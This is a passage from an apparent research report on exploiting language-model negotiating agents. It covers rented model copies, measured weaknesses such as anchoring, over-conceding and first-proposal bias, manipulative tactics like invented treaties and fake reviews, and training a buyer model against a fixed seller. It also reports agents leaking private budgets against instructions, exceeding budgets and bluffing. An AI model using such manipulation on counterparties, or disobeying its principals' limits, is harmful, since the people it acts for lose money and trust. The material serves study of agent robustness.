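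| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of 10,000 negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $45 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $4,500 |

The Astra prices come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the other two from Yotta Labs (2026). OpenAI charges only $1 per million tokens for Astra input that its servers have recently processed, so the Astra bill falls to about $3,000 if all the repeated text qualifies. Anthropic's published discounts for repeated text imply ordinary input prices of $8 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so its models are in a similar range.

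The amount of reasoning affects the bill most. At 5,000 output tokens per reply, the Sol runs would cost $5,400 instead of $900. But few sellers need 10,000 runs to choose a quote. Testing three prices against two possible limits, 400 times per combination, takes 2,400 runs and costs $216 on Sol. A seller who gains $6.50 per deal, as in the acceptance-curve example, recovers that after 34 deals.

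### Errors that more runs don't remove

With 10,000 runs at a single price, the standard error falls below 0.004, but this measures only how precisely the seller knows the copy's behavior. If the real agent accepts $90 just 60% of the time, the seller would do better to quote $80. Further runs of the copy won't reveal this, because they average out only random variation, and a difference between the copy and the deployed agent affects every run.

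**Sampling settings** partly control the random variation in an agent's answers. The main one, temperature, determines how often a model picks something other than its most likely next word. If acceptance depended on a single random choice between yes and no, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 would raise an acceptance rate of 0.85 to 0.92. At a temperature of zero, the agent would always choose the likelier answer, so it would accept $98 every time instead of 60% of the time, and the seller's best quote would change.

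Real models seem less sensitive, since a decision usually follows a long stretch of reasoning. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, varied the sampling settings of four models on two tests and found no significant change in accuracy. However, those tests had correct answers, and a close decision about price might shift more. Yan and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 don't let users change the temperature, so the problem doesn't arise with those models.

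If the other side's agent has a hidden instruction that the tester's copy lacks, every test run can be off in the same direction. OpenClaw, one of the agent programs Yan and colleagues tested, adds a warning that outside content is untrusted. Given ten answers, their method recognised Claude Sonnet 5 only 67.1% of the time in OpenClaw, compared with 90% or more in the other three programs. They suggest that the warning changed the model's choices. An instruction about sellers' opening demands could similarly change how an agent bargains.

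Consumer chatbots also have hidden instructions and other software that outsiders can't inspect. Wang and colleagues sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and the closest matching API models. The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but some differences were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API on a test of sycophancy, which checks whether a model sides with the user in a dispute even after the roles are reversed. A seller practising against the API version would therefore have underestimated how readily the website version takes the user's side.

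Adding the system prompts that circulate online, which may be incomplete or out of date, barely narrowed the accuracy gap. Its average size fell from 6.5 points to 6.4 across the five systems Wang and colleagues could test this way. Differences between the chat window and the API also vary by model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat window as through the API, but that the two versions of ChatGPT-5 differed much less overall.

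This evidence applies most directly to consumer assistants. If a company builds its purchasing agent on the API, the agent and the seller's copy reach the model the same way, so the seller has to guess what the company added, but not what a chatbot website would add.

**Tools and memory.** An agent that can look up a rival's price of $75 should refuse $90 more often than a copy without that tool. The seller can give the copy an imitation of the tool, have it return a range of plausible prices, and average over them as with the limits. Live web search is harder to imitate. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked for product advice through ChatGPT's website and its API within a fraction of a second of each other. On average, the two shared 12% of the websites they cited. Some of that difference is ordinary variation, since repeating a question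 on the ChatGPT website gave an overlap of 26%. An agent with a record of the seller's earlier discounts may also hold out for another one, which a copy without that record has no reason to do.

Some tendencies persist when an agent's tools and instructions change. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), shopping agents favoured products in certain positions on a page. They still did so when told to ignore position, and when a plain text list replaced the web page. A seller can rely more on a weakness that appears in several set-ups than on one that depends on a particular set-up.

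An update can reverse a model's tendency. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference moved from the bottom row of products to the top. A seller still relying on the old results would have sought a place in the wrong row.

Developers offer some models under dated names that refer to one fixed version, and others under names that always refer to the latest version. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), for example, used "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" alongside a dated version of GPT-5.4. The seller may not know which kind the buyer has chosen. Repeating 400 runs on Sol costs $36, and a change of more than about five percentage points in an acceptance rate near 0.85 suggests that the rented model has changed, but this test cannot show whether the buyer's agent has changed too.

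### Checking the copy against real deals

Only real negotiations test the whole copy at once, and they are scarce. Suppose the copy predicts that 85% of buyers' agents will accept $90, but only 14 of the first 20 do. If the prediction were right, the standard error for 20 deals would be 0.08, so the observed 70% is a little under two standard errors below it. The copy may be wrong, but the gap could also be chance. If the true rate were 75%, the seller would need about 115 deals to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level.

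Comparing conversations takes fewer deals. White and colleagues trained a program to judge whether two conversations came from the same model with the same instructions. It scored a matching pair above a non-matching pair 77% of the time when given one conversation from each agent, and 94% of the time when given 50 from each. Guessing would achieve 50%. The program reached up to 93% on the live assistants of five airlines, after the researchers removed the airlines' names and changed the travel details. A seller could use such a program to reject copies that write differently from the real agent. But two agents with different price limits may write in much the same way, so a good match is weak evidence of what either would pay.

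No published study seems to develop bargaining tactics on a bare API model and then test them on someone else's commercial agent. The closest studies each cover part of this process. White and colleagues worked with live commercial assistants but did not test bargaining tactics on them. Pasquini and colleagues identified a model and then tailored an attack to it, but only in applications they ran themselves. It is therefore unknown whether a seller who gains $6.50 per negotiation against a copy would keep most of that gain against the real agent, or would lose money by quoting too high a price.

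## Measured weaknesses of language-model negotiators

Practising against a copy helps only if the agent's weakness also appears in the real negotiation. Variation from one run to the next does little harm to a seller who meets many buyers. If a high opening price raises the final price by $15 in half of all negotiations and lowers it by $5 in the other half, the seller still gains $5 on average. Variation between sets of instructions matters more. If the same opening price raises the final price by $5 under one kind of instructions and lowers it by $5 under another, a seller who practises against the first kind and then meets the second will lose money.

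Researchers have measured several weaknesses, mostly by having two language models bargain over simulated purchases. Few set out to study practicing against a model in advance, but many ran similar negotiations often enough to show which tendencies repeat.

### Conceding too much

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) tests agents that buy one product for a user. The buyer's agent knows the most its user would pay, and the seller's agent knows the least the seller would take. The seller's agent always opens with a price above the buyer's limit, and the two then have up to ten rounds to agree. Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers, always against a Gemini 3 Flash seller, so differences in the results came from the buyers. The score is the buyer's share of the surplus, from 0 if the price equals the buyer's limit to 1 if it equals the seller's.

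All four models completed nearly every purchase but scored close to zero. In the $100/$60 example, a score near zero means paying about $100. Microsoft then told the agents to consult every available source and push for the best result for the user. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by 0.12, which would lower that price by $4.80, while GPT-4.1 barely changed.

A second score compares each of the agent's moves with what a simple, competent negotiator would have done, such as opening with a favourable figure and conceding only after trying better options. GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores in 95% of purchases. The three newer models mostly made the right kind of moves instead of accepting whatever the seller offered, but they still got less than half of the surplus in about 90% of purchases.

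The seller's agent did not know the buyer's limit, yet the price ended up close to it. A likely reason is that the buyer's agent treats the limit as a target, bargaining until the price drops just below it and then accepting. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes similar behaviour in the experiments that Stanford HAI's article summarises. The researchers paired nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 products, from electronics to real estate, and gave the buyer one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale price to 20% above the retail price.

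The buyers were always instructed to get the lowest possible price, but their discounts shrank as their budgets grew. The largest and smallest average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with a small budget can only buy at a steep discount. However, buyers with budgets at or above the retail price also tended to accept the first offer within their budget.

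A seller may therefore not need to guess the buyer's limit. It can ask for more than any buyer would pay and come down slowly until the agent accepts. The weakness appeared in all four of Microsoft's buyers, with and without the extra instructions, so it is stable enough for a seller to rely on. But exploiting it takes little practice, and practice can add little when an ordinary seller already gets nearly the whole surplus. Microsoft also tested deliberately manipulative sellers, and the buyers that kept negotiating with them did about as badly as with ordinary sellers.

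Manipulation had more effect in the benchmark's other task, in which an agent arranges a meeting and tries to get a time its user likes. The models did better at this than at buying, so they had more room to do worse, and manipulative requests substantially lowered the scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### The pull of the opening price

Under the crude halfway rule from the $100/$60 example, each extra dollar on the seller's opening figure adds fifty cents to the price. Some real models come close to that. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, had three early Gemini models buy a camera from a seller who opened at $550 in one version and $520 in another. In a third version the buyer named the first price. The models paid these average prices:

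| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Each extra dollar in the seller's opening price raised what the three buyers paid by 42, 49 and 18 cents. Two of the buyers did better when they made the first offer, while the third, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did slightly worse.

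Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar pattern in a more complicated negotiation. Their agents bargained over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty, and each agent had private weights for the importance of each term. The agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. Across 123 deals for a sedan, the first price that either side proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the weight each side put on price predicted it only weakly. The agents chose their own opening prices, so this is only a correlation. The camera experiment is better evidence that the opening causes the result, because the researchers set the opening price.

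*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how well such behaviour repeats. The researchers ran the same house sale 100 times for each of four small OpenAI models, with the same model playing both sides. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer would pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. In records of people negotiating the same sale, the median price was $230,000, halfway between the two limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus, while o4-mini settled at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

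The middle half of each model's prices fell within a band $1,400 to $2,000 wide, so a counterparty could predict the result quite well. But the human prices varied no more than this, so the models weren't unusually predictable. They differed from people mainly in the prices they settled on. As buyers, all four models anchored their offers at $225,000, which was also the seller's secret limit. The experiment's numbers may partly explain this, since $225,000 is a natural round figure to offer on a $240,000 house.

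Some of this regularity disappeared when Shah and colleagues changed the prompt. They told the agents about their alternatives and deadlines, and either included or left out a description of the house and recent sales nearby. With a seller in a weak position, o4-mini settled at a median of $235,000 with the description and $225,000 without it, so a few paragraphs of background moved the price from one end of the bargaining range to the other. GPT-4.1-mini moved from $225,000 to $232,500, and GPT-4o-mini stayed at $225,000.

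Bargaining strength also had little effect on how the models negotiated. Sellers with poor alternatives and little time still opened high, and buyers in a strong position sometimes conceded more than buyers in a weak one. A counterparty in a weak position could benefit, since the agent may not use its advantage.

Practice probably helps a seller most in exploiting anchoring. Even without testing, a seller can expect a higher opening price to raise the final price, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the prompt, and an opening that is too high can end the talks. Finding the best opening would take many runs, and the practice copy would need roughly the same background information as the real agent. Some models are also erratic within a single negotiation. People rarely lower an offer they have made, but Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, cut its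 offer to $475 and then $450, and then returned to $480 and bought.

### Taking the first proposal

When several sellers compete for one buyer, the order in which they reply can matter more than what they offer. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The researchers put the overall advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. The least biased case was GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. It took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of about 4.5. (Microsoft's later summary of this research gives 93% as the highest rate of first-proposal acceptance.)

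The order of businesses in the search results had much less effect. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. These models could compare items they saw side by side, but they often bought before a second proposal arrived.

An agent that accepts the first proposal it receives loses money when a better one would have arrived later. Bansal and colleagues found indirect evidence of such losses when they gave agents 100 search results instead of three. Customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that agents with more results talk to more unsuitable businesses, so a poor proposal is more likely to arrive first. The extra text may also have worsened the models' choices.

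Every model tested preferred first proposals in both the restaurant and contractor markets, although the researchers repeated each experiment only five times. A seller can exploit this preference without a copy of the model by answering quickly. If every seller does so, the one with the fastest software has the advantage. A copy would be more useful for finding out how poor a first proposal can be before the agent waits for another.

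### Private limits and false claims

The deployed agent sometimes reveals the buyer's private limit, which a rented copy of the model does not contain. Zhu, Sun and colleagues told buyers' agents not to reveal their budgets unless necessary, but many did when the seller asked early in the conversation. The seller then quoted a price close to that budget, even when the price was above retail, and the buyer accepted. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and the two DeepSeek models avoided paying more than retail, but the other four models paid more in some negotiations where they had large budgets. In the house sale, sellers running on three of the four models also often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions.

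A seller loses almost nothing by asking for the budget, so it is worth trying even on an agent that rarely answers. By practicing, the seller could learn which wording works best and when to ask.

A language model may, however, make poor use of the limit once it knows it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had models trade ten cheap household goods such as rice and soap, with the same model on both sides. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's figure was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied which side knew the other's exact limit, and ran 80 negotiations for each model in each condition. A side that did not know the exact limit knew only the range it came from. The buyer received these shares of the surplus, counting failed talks as zero:

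| Model | Neither side knows | Both know | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 52% | 70% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 56% | 69% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 53% | 66% | 37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 50% | 59% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 56% | 58% | 35% |

In all five models, the side with better information got less of the surplus, although game theory predicts it should get more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the side that doesn't know the other's limit makes an ambitious demand and the informed side concedes towards it.

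A seller who learns the buyer's limit and passes it to its own language model may get a worse deal. With GPT-5.5 on both sides, the seller's share of the surplus fell from 56% when neither side knew the other's limit to 41% when only the seller knew, a loss of about $6 on a $40 surplus. The seller would do better to use the buyer's limit to set a fixed opening price and a fixed lowest price, and let the model handle only the conversation.

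Cosentino and colleagues studied why information helps so little. When they gave the seller's agent a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain was more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss was less than two and could be due to chance. The agents understood the information. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of what informed buyers' agents had written about the seller's priorities was correct. However, they tended to offer what the other side wanted without asking for anything in return.

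When the two sides preferred different interiors, warranties or other options, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Among informed agents, the requirement raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20% and did not make the deals more efficient.

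Knowing an agent's priorities could be more useful to a person or program that insists on something in return for concessions. A seller could test a copy of the agent's model to find which terms it gives up most easily, then hold firm on those and concede on the others.

False claims seem to be less useful than ambitious numbers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate every conversation for honesty and credulity, each from 0 to 4. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The agents they were trying to mislead averaged between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Yet these agents got the larger share of the surplus. The ratings are one model's judgement, but the pattern was the same for all five models and in both roles. The pattern is less certain to hold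 for expensive goods, or when the two sides take turns making offers.

### Broken budgets

Some agents agree to prices that their instructions forbid. Zhu, Sun and colleagues measured how often buyers exceeded their budgets and how often sellers sold below cost. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did worst on both measures, with 11.8% of negotiations over budget and 7.9% below cost. GPT-3.5 went over budget in 6.3% of cases, o3 in 2.7%, GPT-4.1 in 2.2%, DeepSeek-R1 in 1.7% and GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%.

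Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price. Some of those budgets were below even the seller's cost, so no acceptable deal existed and the buyer should have walked away. Weak buyers sometimes neither bought nor walked away, but kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price, until the 30-round limit ended the talks without a sale.

The stronger models exceed their budgets too rarely for sellers to rely on it. If an agent exceeds its budget in 2% of negotiations and overpays by $10 each time, the seller gains an average of 20 cents per negotiation. A seller who quotes above the budget hoping for this mistake would lose far more from failed sales. Small models make it more often, but a seller would first have to find a buyer who uses one.

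The seller's choice of model mattered more than the buyer's in these experiments. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. A buyer might therefore gain more than a seller from learning which model the other side uses.

### Tests against known opponents and known equilibria

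Two copies of the same model may split the surplus evenly because both concede too much. An even split therefore doesn't show that the model would do well against someone who concedes less. To measure exploitability, researchers need either an opponent that tailors its strategy to beat the model or an equilibrium to compare with.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, studies auctions, markets and public goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a pot that benefits everyone. It uses these games because researchers can compute their equilibria, whereas haggling has many equilibria. It compares the models' play with the computed equilibria and tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. Across several games, the models conceded too much, were swayed by anchors and gave way under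 strategic pressure. They also often reached inefficient results, even in simple games.

This comes closer to the definition of exploitability than the haggling studies do. But departing from equilibrium isn't always a mistake. In a standard public goods game, the equilibrium is to contribute nothing, yet the group does better if everyone contributes. A selfish opponent can take advantage of a model that contributes, but a firm might still want such a model for dealing with long-term partners.

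*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models at price haggling against a program instead of a second language model, because when two models bargain, a poor result may come from a weak agent or a strong opponent. The program follows rules that the researchers know and the agent does not. It has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a friendly, neutral or aggressive manner. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, including some where no price would suit both sides and the agent should leave.

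When a deal is possible, an agent's overall score is its deal rate multiplied by its average share of the surplus in the deals it makes. An agent that closes 98% of deals and gets 30% of the surplus scores about 0.29, while one that closes 85% and gets 60% scores 0.51. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models closed almost every possible deal but differed in the share of the surplus they got. A company that judges its purchasing agent by the number of deals it completes would miss this difference.

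Because the opponent's rules are known, the researchers can also calculate the best possible play against it. They then give the agent all the relevant facts about the opponent and measure how much of its shortfall remains. If the agent still does badly, it is failing to use the information well, as the agents that bargained over cars did.

### Evidence that models negotiate well

At least one model has negotiated well against people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course at a leading American business school. In one exercise, GPT-5 negotiated to buy a property from students, with price as the only issue. Across 68 completed deals, GPT-5 got 60.3% of the surplus. In the $100/$60 example, it would pay about $76. GPT-5 got significantly more than the students both on its own and with extra software that tracked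 what the other side wanted and planned each round.

In a second exercise, students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with seven terms. The students had just taken lessons on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had the extra software. Across 40 deals, the students got 53.8% of the surplus, a lead so small that it could be due to chance.

Most of the models that Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested also kept to their walk-away limits every time. GPT-4.1 did so in 97.8% of cases and ERNIE 4.5 in 95.0%. These rates are high partly because of how the researchers selected the models. They started with 326 and kept 13, dropping those that failed to walk away when no good deal was possible, had technical problems, or could not complete a test negotiation.

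In matches between models, the side that lied more often tended to get somewhat more of the surplus, which suggests that bluffing sometimes helps. A counterparty may also be able to learn a model's bluffing habits by practicing against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% lie rate in price-only negotiations, compared with 23% in negotiations over several terms. A counterparty that knew this could give less weight to the agent's claims about rival offers.

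The leading models also resisted several familiar sales tactics. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses invent awards and customer reviews, or warn of food poisoning at their competitors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly ignored these claims, and Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were easier to sway. But the researchers wrote these tactics by hand, and an automated search might find wording that works better.

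These experiments suggest a seller should spend its practice runs on numbers and timing before working on persuasion. The three models that mostly ignored invented awards still strongly favoured the first proposal they received.

### Why results differ so much

GPT-5 got 60% of the surplus against business students, while GPT-5.4, a later model from the same developer, got almost nothing in Microsoft's test. Both models were buyers negotiating only over price. Both scores are shares of the surplus, so the scoring doesn't explain the gap, although the 60% figure leaves out failed negotiations.

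Gemini 3 Flash doesn't seem to be an exceptional negotiator, though a stronger opponent is one possible explanation for the difference. In Microsoft's test, it got nearly everything as the seller but nearly nothing as the buyer against a seller running on the same model, doing as badly as the other buyers. Its success as the seller therefore probably came from the rules of the test. The seller always opened, and always above the buyer's limit, whereas in the property exercise the buyer opened about half the time. Because opening prices strongly affect models, this could explain much of the difference.

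The instructions differed too. Zhu, Cui and colleagues gave each side a business-school case with its own constraints, interests and alternatives to a deal, while the basic version of Microsoft's test gave the agent only a description of its role and tools. GPT-5 was also the best price negotiator among the models in *PieArena* when they ran without extra software, so the match against students shows what a leading model can do, and a typical one might do worse. Running the same model through both tests, changing one feature at a time, would show how much each difference matters.

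A seller should practise under the rules of the real negotiation, because an agent that concedes everything when the other side makes the first offer may hold firm when it names the first price itself. The model's age also matters, since the newest models in these experiments include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-6 may have different weaknesses.

Good results against students also don't show that an agent is hard to exploit. The students had studied negotiation, but they had not practiced thousands of times against GPT-5 to find the openings and concessions that worked best on it. GPT-5 could negotiate better than most people and still lose money to a seller who has practiced against it, just as the Leduc poker agent lost far more to an opponent trained to beat it.

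## Finding the best tactics by search and by training

A seller who chooses between three quotes can find the best response with a little arithmetic. In a full negotiation, the seller chooses an opening figure, a series of concessions and the wording of every message, and there are too many combinations to try them all.

The seller has two practical ways to get close to the best response. It can search by writing many tactics, running each one against the rented copy and keeping those that earn the most. The result is a set of written instructions that any model or salesperson can follow. Or the seller can train its own language model, adjusting the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its replies) until it earns more against the copy. This produces a new negotiating model, but it requires one whose weights the seller can change.

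### Thirty thousand ways to buy coffee beans

A language model asked for manipulative bargaining tactics mostly suggests familiar ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. To get stranger ones, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, gave a model a Wikipedia article and a description of a simulated market, and had it turn the article into tactics. They used about 2,500 articles and got roughly 12 tactics from each, or some 30,000 in total. In one tactic, drawn from an article on neural networks, the buyer claims that its payment software has reached a mathematical ceiling of $3 per bean. In another, based on crocodile tears, the buyer laments how little it can offer while keeping the offer low.

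A buyer running on GPT-5.1 then used these tactics against a seller's agent. The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8, so both sides gain at any price between $4 and $8. They have five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. Huang and colleagues count the seller's agent as vulnerable when it sells for less than $4 a bean, because it would have done better by keeping the beans.

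When GPT-5 played both sides 1,000 times without the tactics, it never sold at a loss. Against the tactics, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in 17.1%. The tactics very probably caused GPT-5's losses. If it sold at a loss 0.5% of the time without them, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 runs would be under 1%.

The 17.1% figure for Qwen3-4B is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues give no loss rate for that model without the tactics. In the experiments by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, another small Qwen model sold below cost in 7.9% of ordinary negotiations, so some of Qwen3-4B's losses may have happened even without the tactics.

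### What a 0.5% loss rate leaves out

A loss rate of one in 200 could still be exploitable, because it is an average over all the tactics and a counterparty would use only the best ones. Suppose each of the 30,000 tactics ran once against GPT-5, and 150 of them produced a loss, for an average of 0.5%. Those 150 might work every time, which would give the counterparty 150 dependable tricks. But the average would be the same if every tactic worked once in 200 tries, and then the counterparty would gain nothing by choosing among them.

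Running each of the 150 successful tactics 20 more times, for 3,000 negotiations in total, would show whether they are dependable or first succeeded by luck. Nearly all of these negotiations will end in a loss for the seller if the tactics are dependable, but only about 15 will if the first successes were luck. The check would cost about $540, at double the earlier estimate of nine cents per negotiation on GPT-6 Sol because a model now plays each side. Huang and colleagues describe their tactics as reliable but do not report how often any single tactic works when repeated.

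Luck can also distort ordinary price tests. Suppose a seller compares 100 scripts that all have a true average of $25.50 per negotiation, like the $90 quote in the earlier example. After 400 runs of each, the best-looking script will seem to earn about $1.30 more than it does. The seller can correct for this by testing the leading scripts on fresh runs.

Testing in stages also saves money. The seller could run 1,000 tactics ten times each, drop the worse half, double the number of runs for the rest, and repeat. Six rounds take about 60,000 runs and leave 16 tactics. Running all 1,000 tactics 400 times each would take 400,000 runs.

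The loss rate also leaves out bad deals inside the bargaining range. At $6 a bean, the coffee buyer can afford five beans, and each side gains $10. At $4.50 it can afford six, so the buyer gains $21 and the seller only $3. The second deal is much worse for the seller but does not count as a loss. An anchor can likewise move the price a long way without pushing either side past its limit. This may explain why Huang and colleagues found that models resisted anchoring, even though camera buyers in the earlier experiments paid up to 49 cents more for each extra dollar in the seller's opening price.

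The loss rate also doesn't measure how often a tactic makes the other agent walk away, so a counterparty should rank tactics by average profit instead.

Huang and colleagues suspect that the strange tactics work because safety training prepares models for tricks that fool people, and few people would believe in a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price of beans at $2. But several of their examples also use a simpler tactic, which is Schelling's idea of binding oneself. The buyer claims that it cannot pay more and gives an odd excuse, such as a treaty, an algorithm or a coin flip. Huang and colleagues observed that blunt ultimatums often failed where the odd versions of the same low offer succeeded, but they give no rates. An experimenter could measure what the excuse adds by comparing each tactic with a plain statement that the buyer cannot pay more than $3.

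### Training a buyer against a fixed seller

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score, and changes its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer this way in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The buyer and the seller both began as Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. Only the buyer's weights changed, so it practised against a fixed copy of the model it had started from.

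If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on price P, the buyer's score, or reward, is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

When a deal is possible, the score is the buyer's share of the surplus. A negotiation that ends without a deal scores 0. For some products the budget is below the seller's cost, and the buyer should walk away. For instance, with a budget of $50 and a cost of $60, buying at $60 scores −1. Offering more than the budget or breaking the required message format ends the negotiation with a score of −1, the lowest possible.

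Each round of training used 64 products and eight negotiations per product, so the 60 rounds came to 30,720 negotiations. The buyer could send up to six messages in each negotiation. The training algorithm compared the eight scores for each product, then made the buyer's choices in the better negotiations more likely and its choices in the worse ones less likely. If seven deals closed at $95 and one at $75, the buyer would learn most from the one at $75. The products came from 930 Amazon listings, of which Liu and colleagues set aside 128 for testing.

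The buyer went through four phases:

- **Rounds 0 to 12.** At first the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, and its share of the surplus rose.
- **Rounds 12 to 20.** Its opening offers became so low that many sellers refused to deal. Negotiations grew longer, and the few very good deals only made up for the lost ones.
- **Rounds 20 to 30.** The buyer raised its opening offers slightly, and sellers began to agree again.
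- **Rounds 30 to 60.** The opening offers fell once more, but this time about 90% of the negotiations that could end in a deal still did.

Liu and colleagues credit the last phase to better persuasion. In their example, the buyer has $56 to spend on a cologne that lists for $70 and costs the seller $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50, then said its maximum was $56 and paid that. After training, it opened at $10, and the seller replied that it could not go below $30. The seller refused the buyer's next offer of $25, then accepted $30, which the buyer called its highest possible offer.

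The buyer's offers alone, apart from its messages, might explain this result. The $10 offer led the seller to quote a price close to its real limit, and the buyer then only had to stay near that price. An experimenter could test this by keeping the trained buyer's offers and replacing its messages with neutral sentences. If the prices stayed the same, a counterparty could copy the sequence of offers without training a model.

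On the 128 test products, against the same seller, the buyers performed as follows:

| Buyer | Average score | Deals reached | Share of surplus in completed deals | Offers over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0% |

With those shares of the surplus, the buyer in the $100/$60 example would pay about $90 before training and $66 after, while GPT-5.4 would pay about $82.

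The software around the seller blocked any sale below cost, so the buyer could not learn the kind of trick Huang and colleagues were looking for. All of the buyer's gains came from within the bargaining range. Even with this rule, the seller kept only about 16% of the surplus in completed deals.

A counterparty could train its own model against a rented copy in the same way, because the method needs only the other side's messages, not its weights. At nine cents per negotiation, the copy's side of 30,720 negotiations would cost less than $2,800. The counterparty would also pay to train its own model, but it would not need its own hardware because it could use a training service, as Liu and colleagues did with Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker.

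Training does not always work this well. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller Qwen3 models in two stages. The models first imitated recorded negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed leading model then brought the number of deals back up but lost part of the gain in surplus share. Bergemann and colleagues blame their scoring rule, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. A counterparty that uses a flawed scoring rule in its practice runs could end up with a tactic that closes many poor deals.

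### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

The clearest case of a strong player losing to an opponent trained specifically against it comes from Go. KataGo is an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The second program could consult KataGo's network while planning, much as the opponent in the Leduc poker experiment could consult its victim's strategy. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

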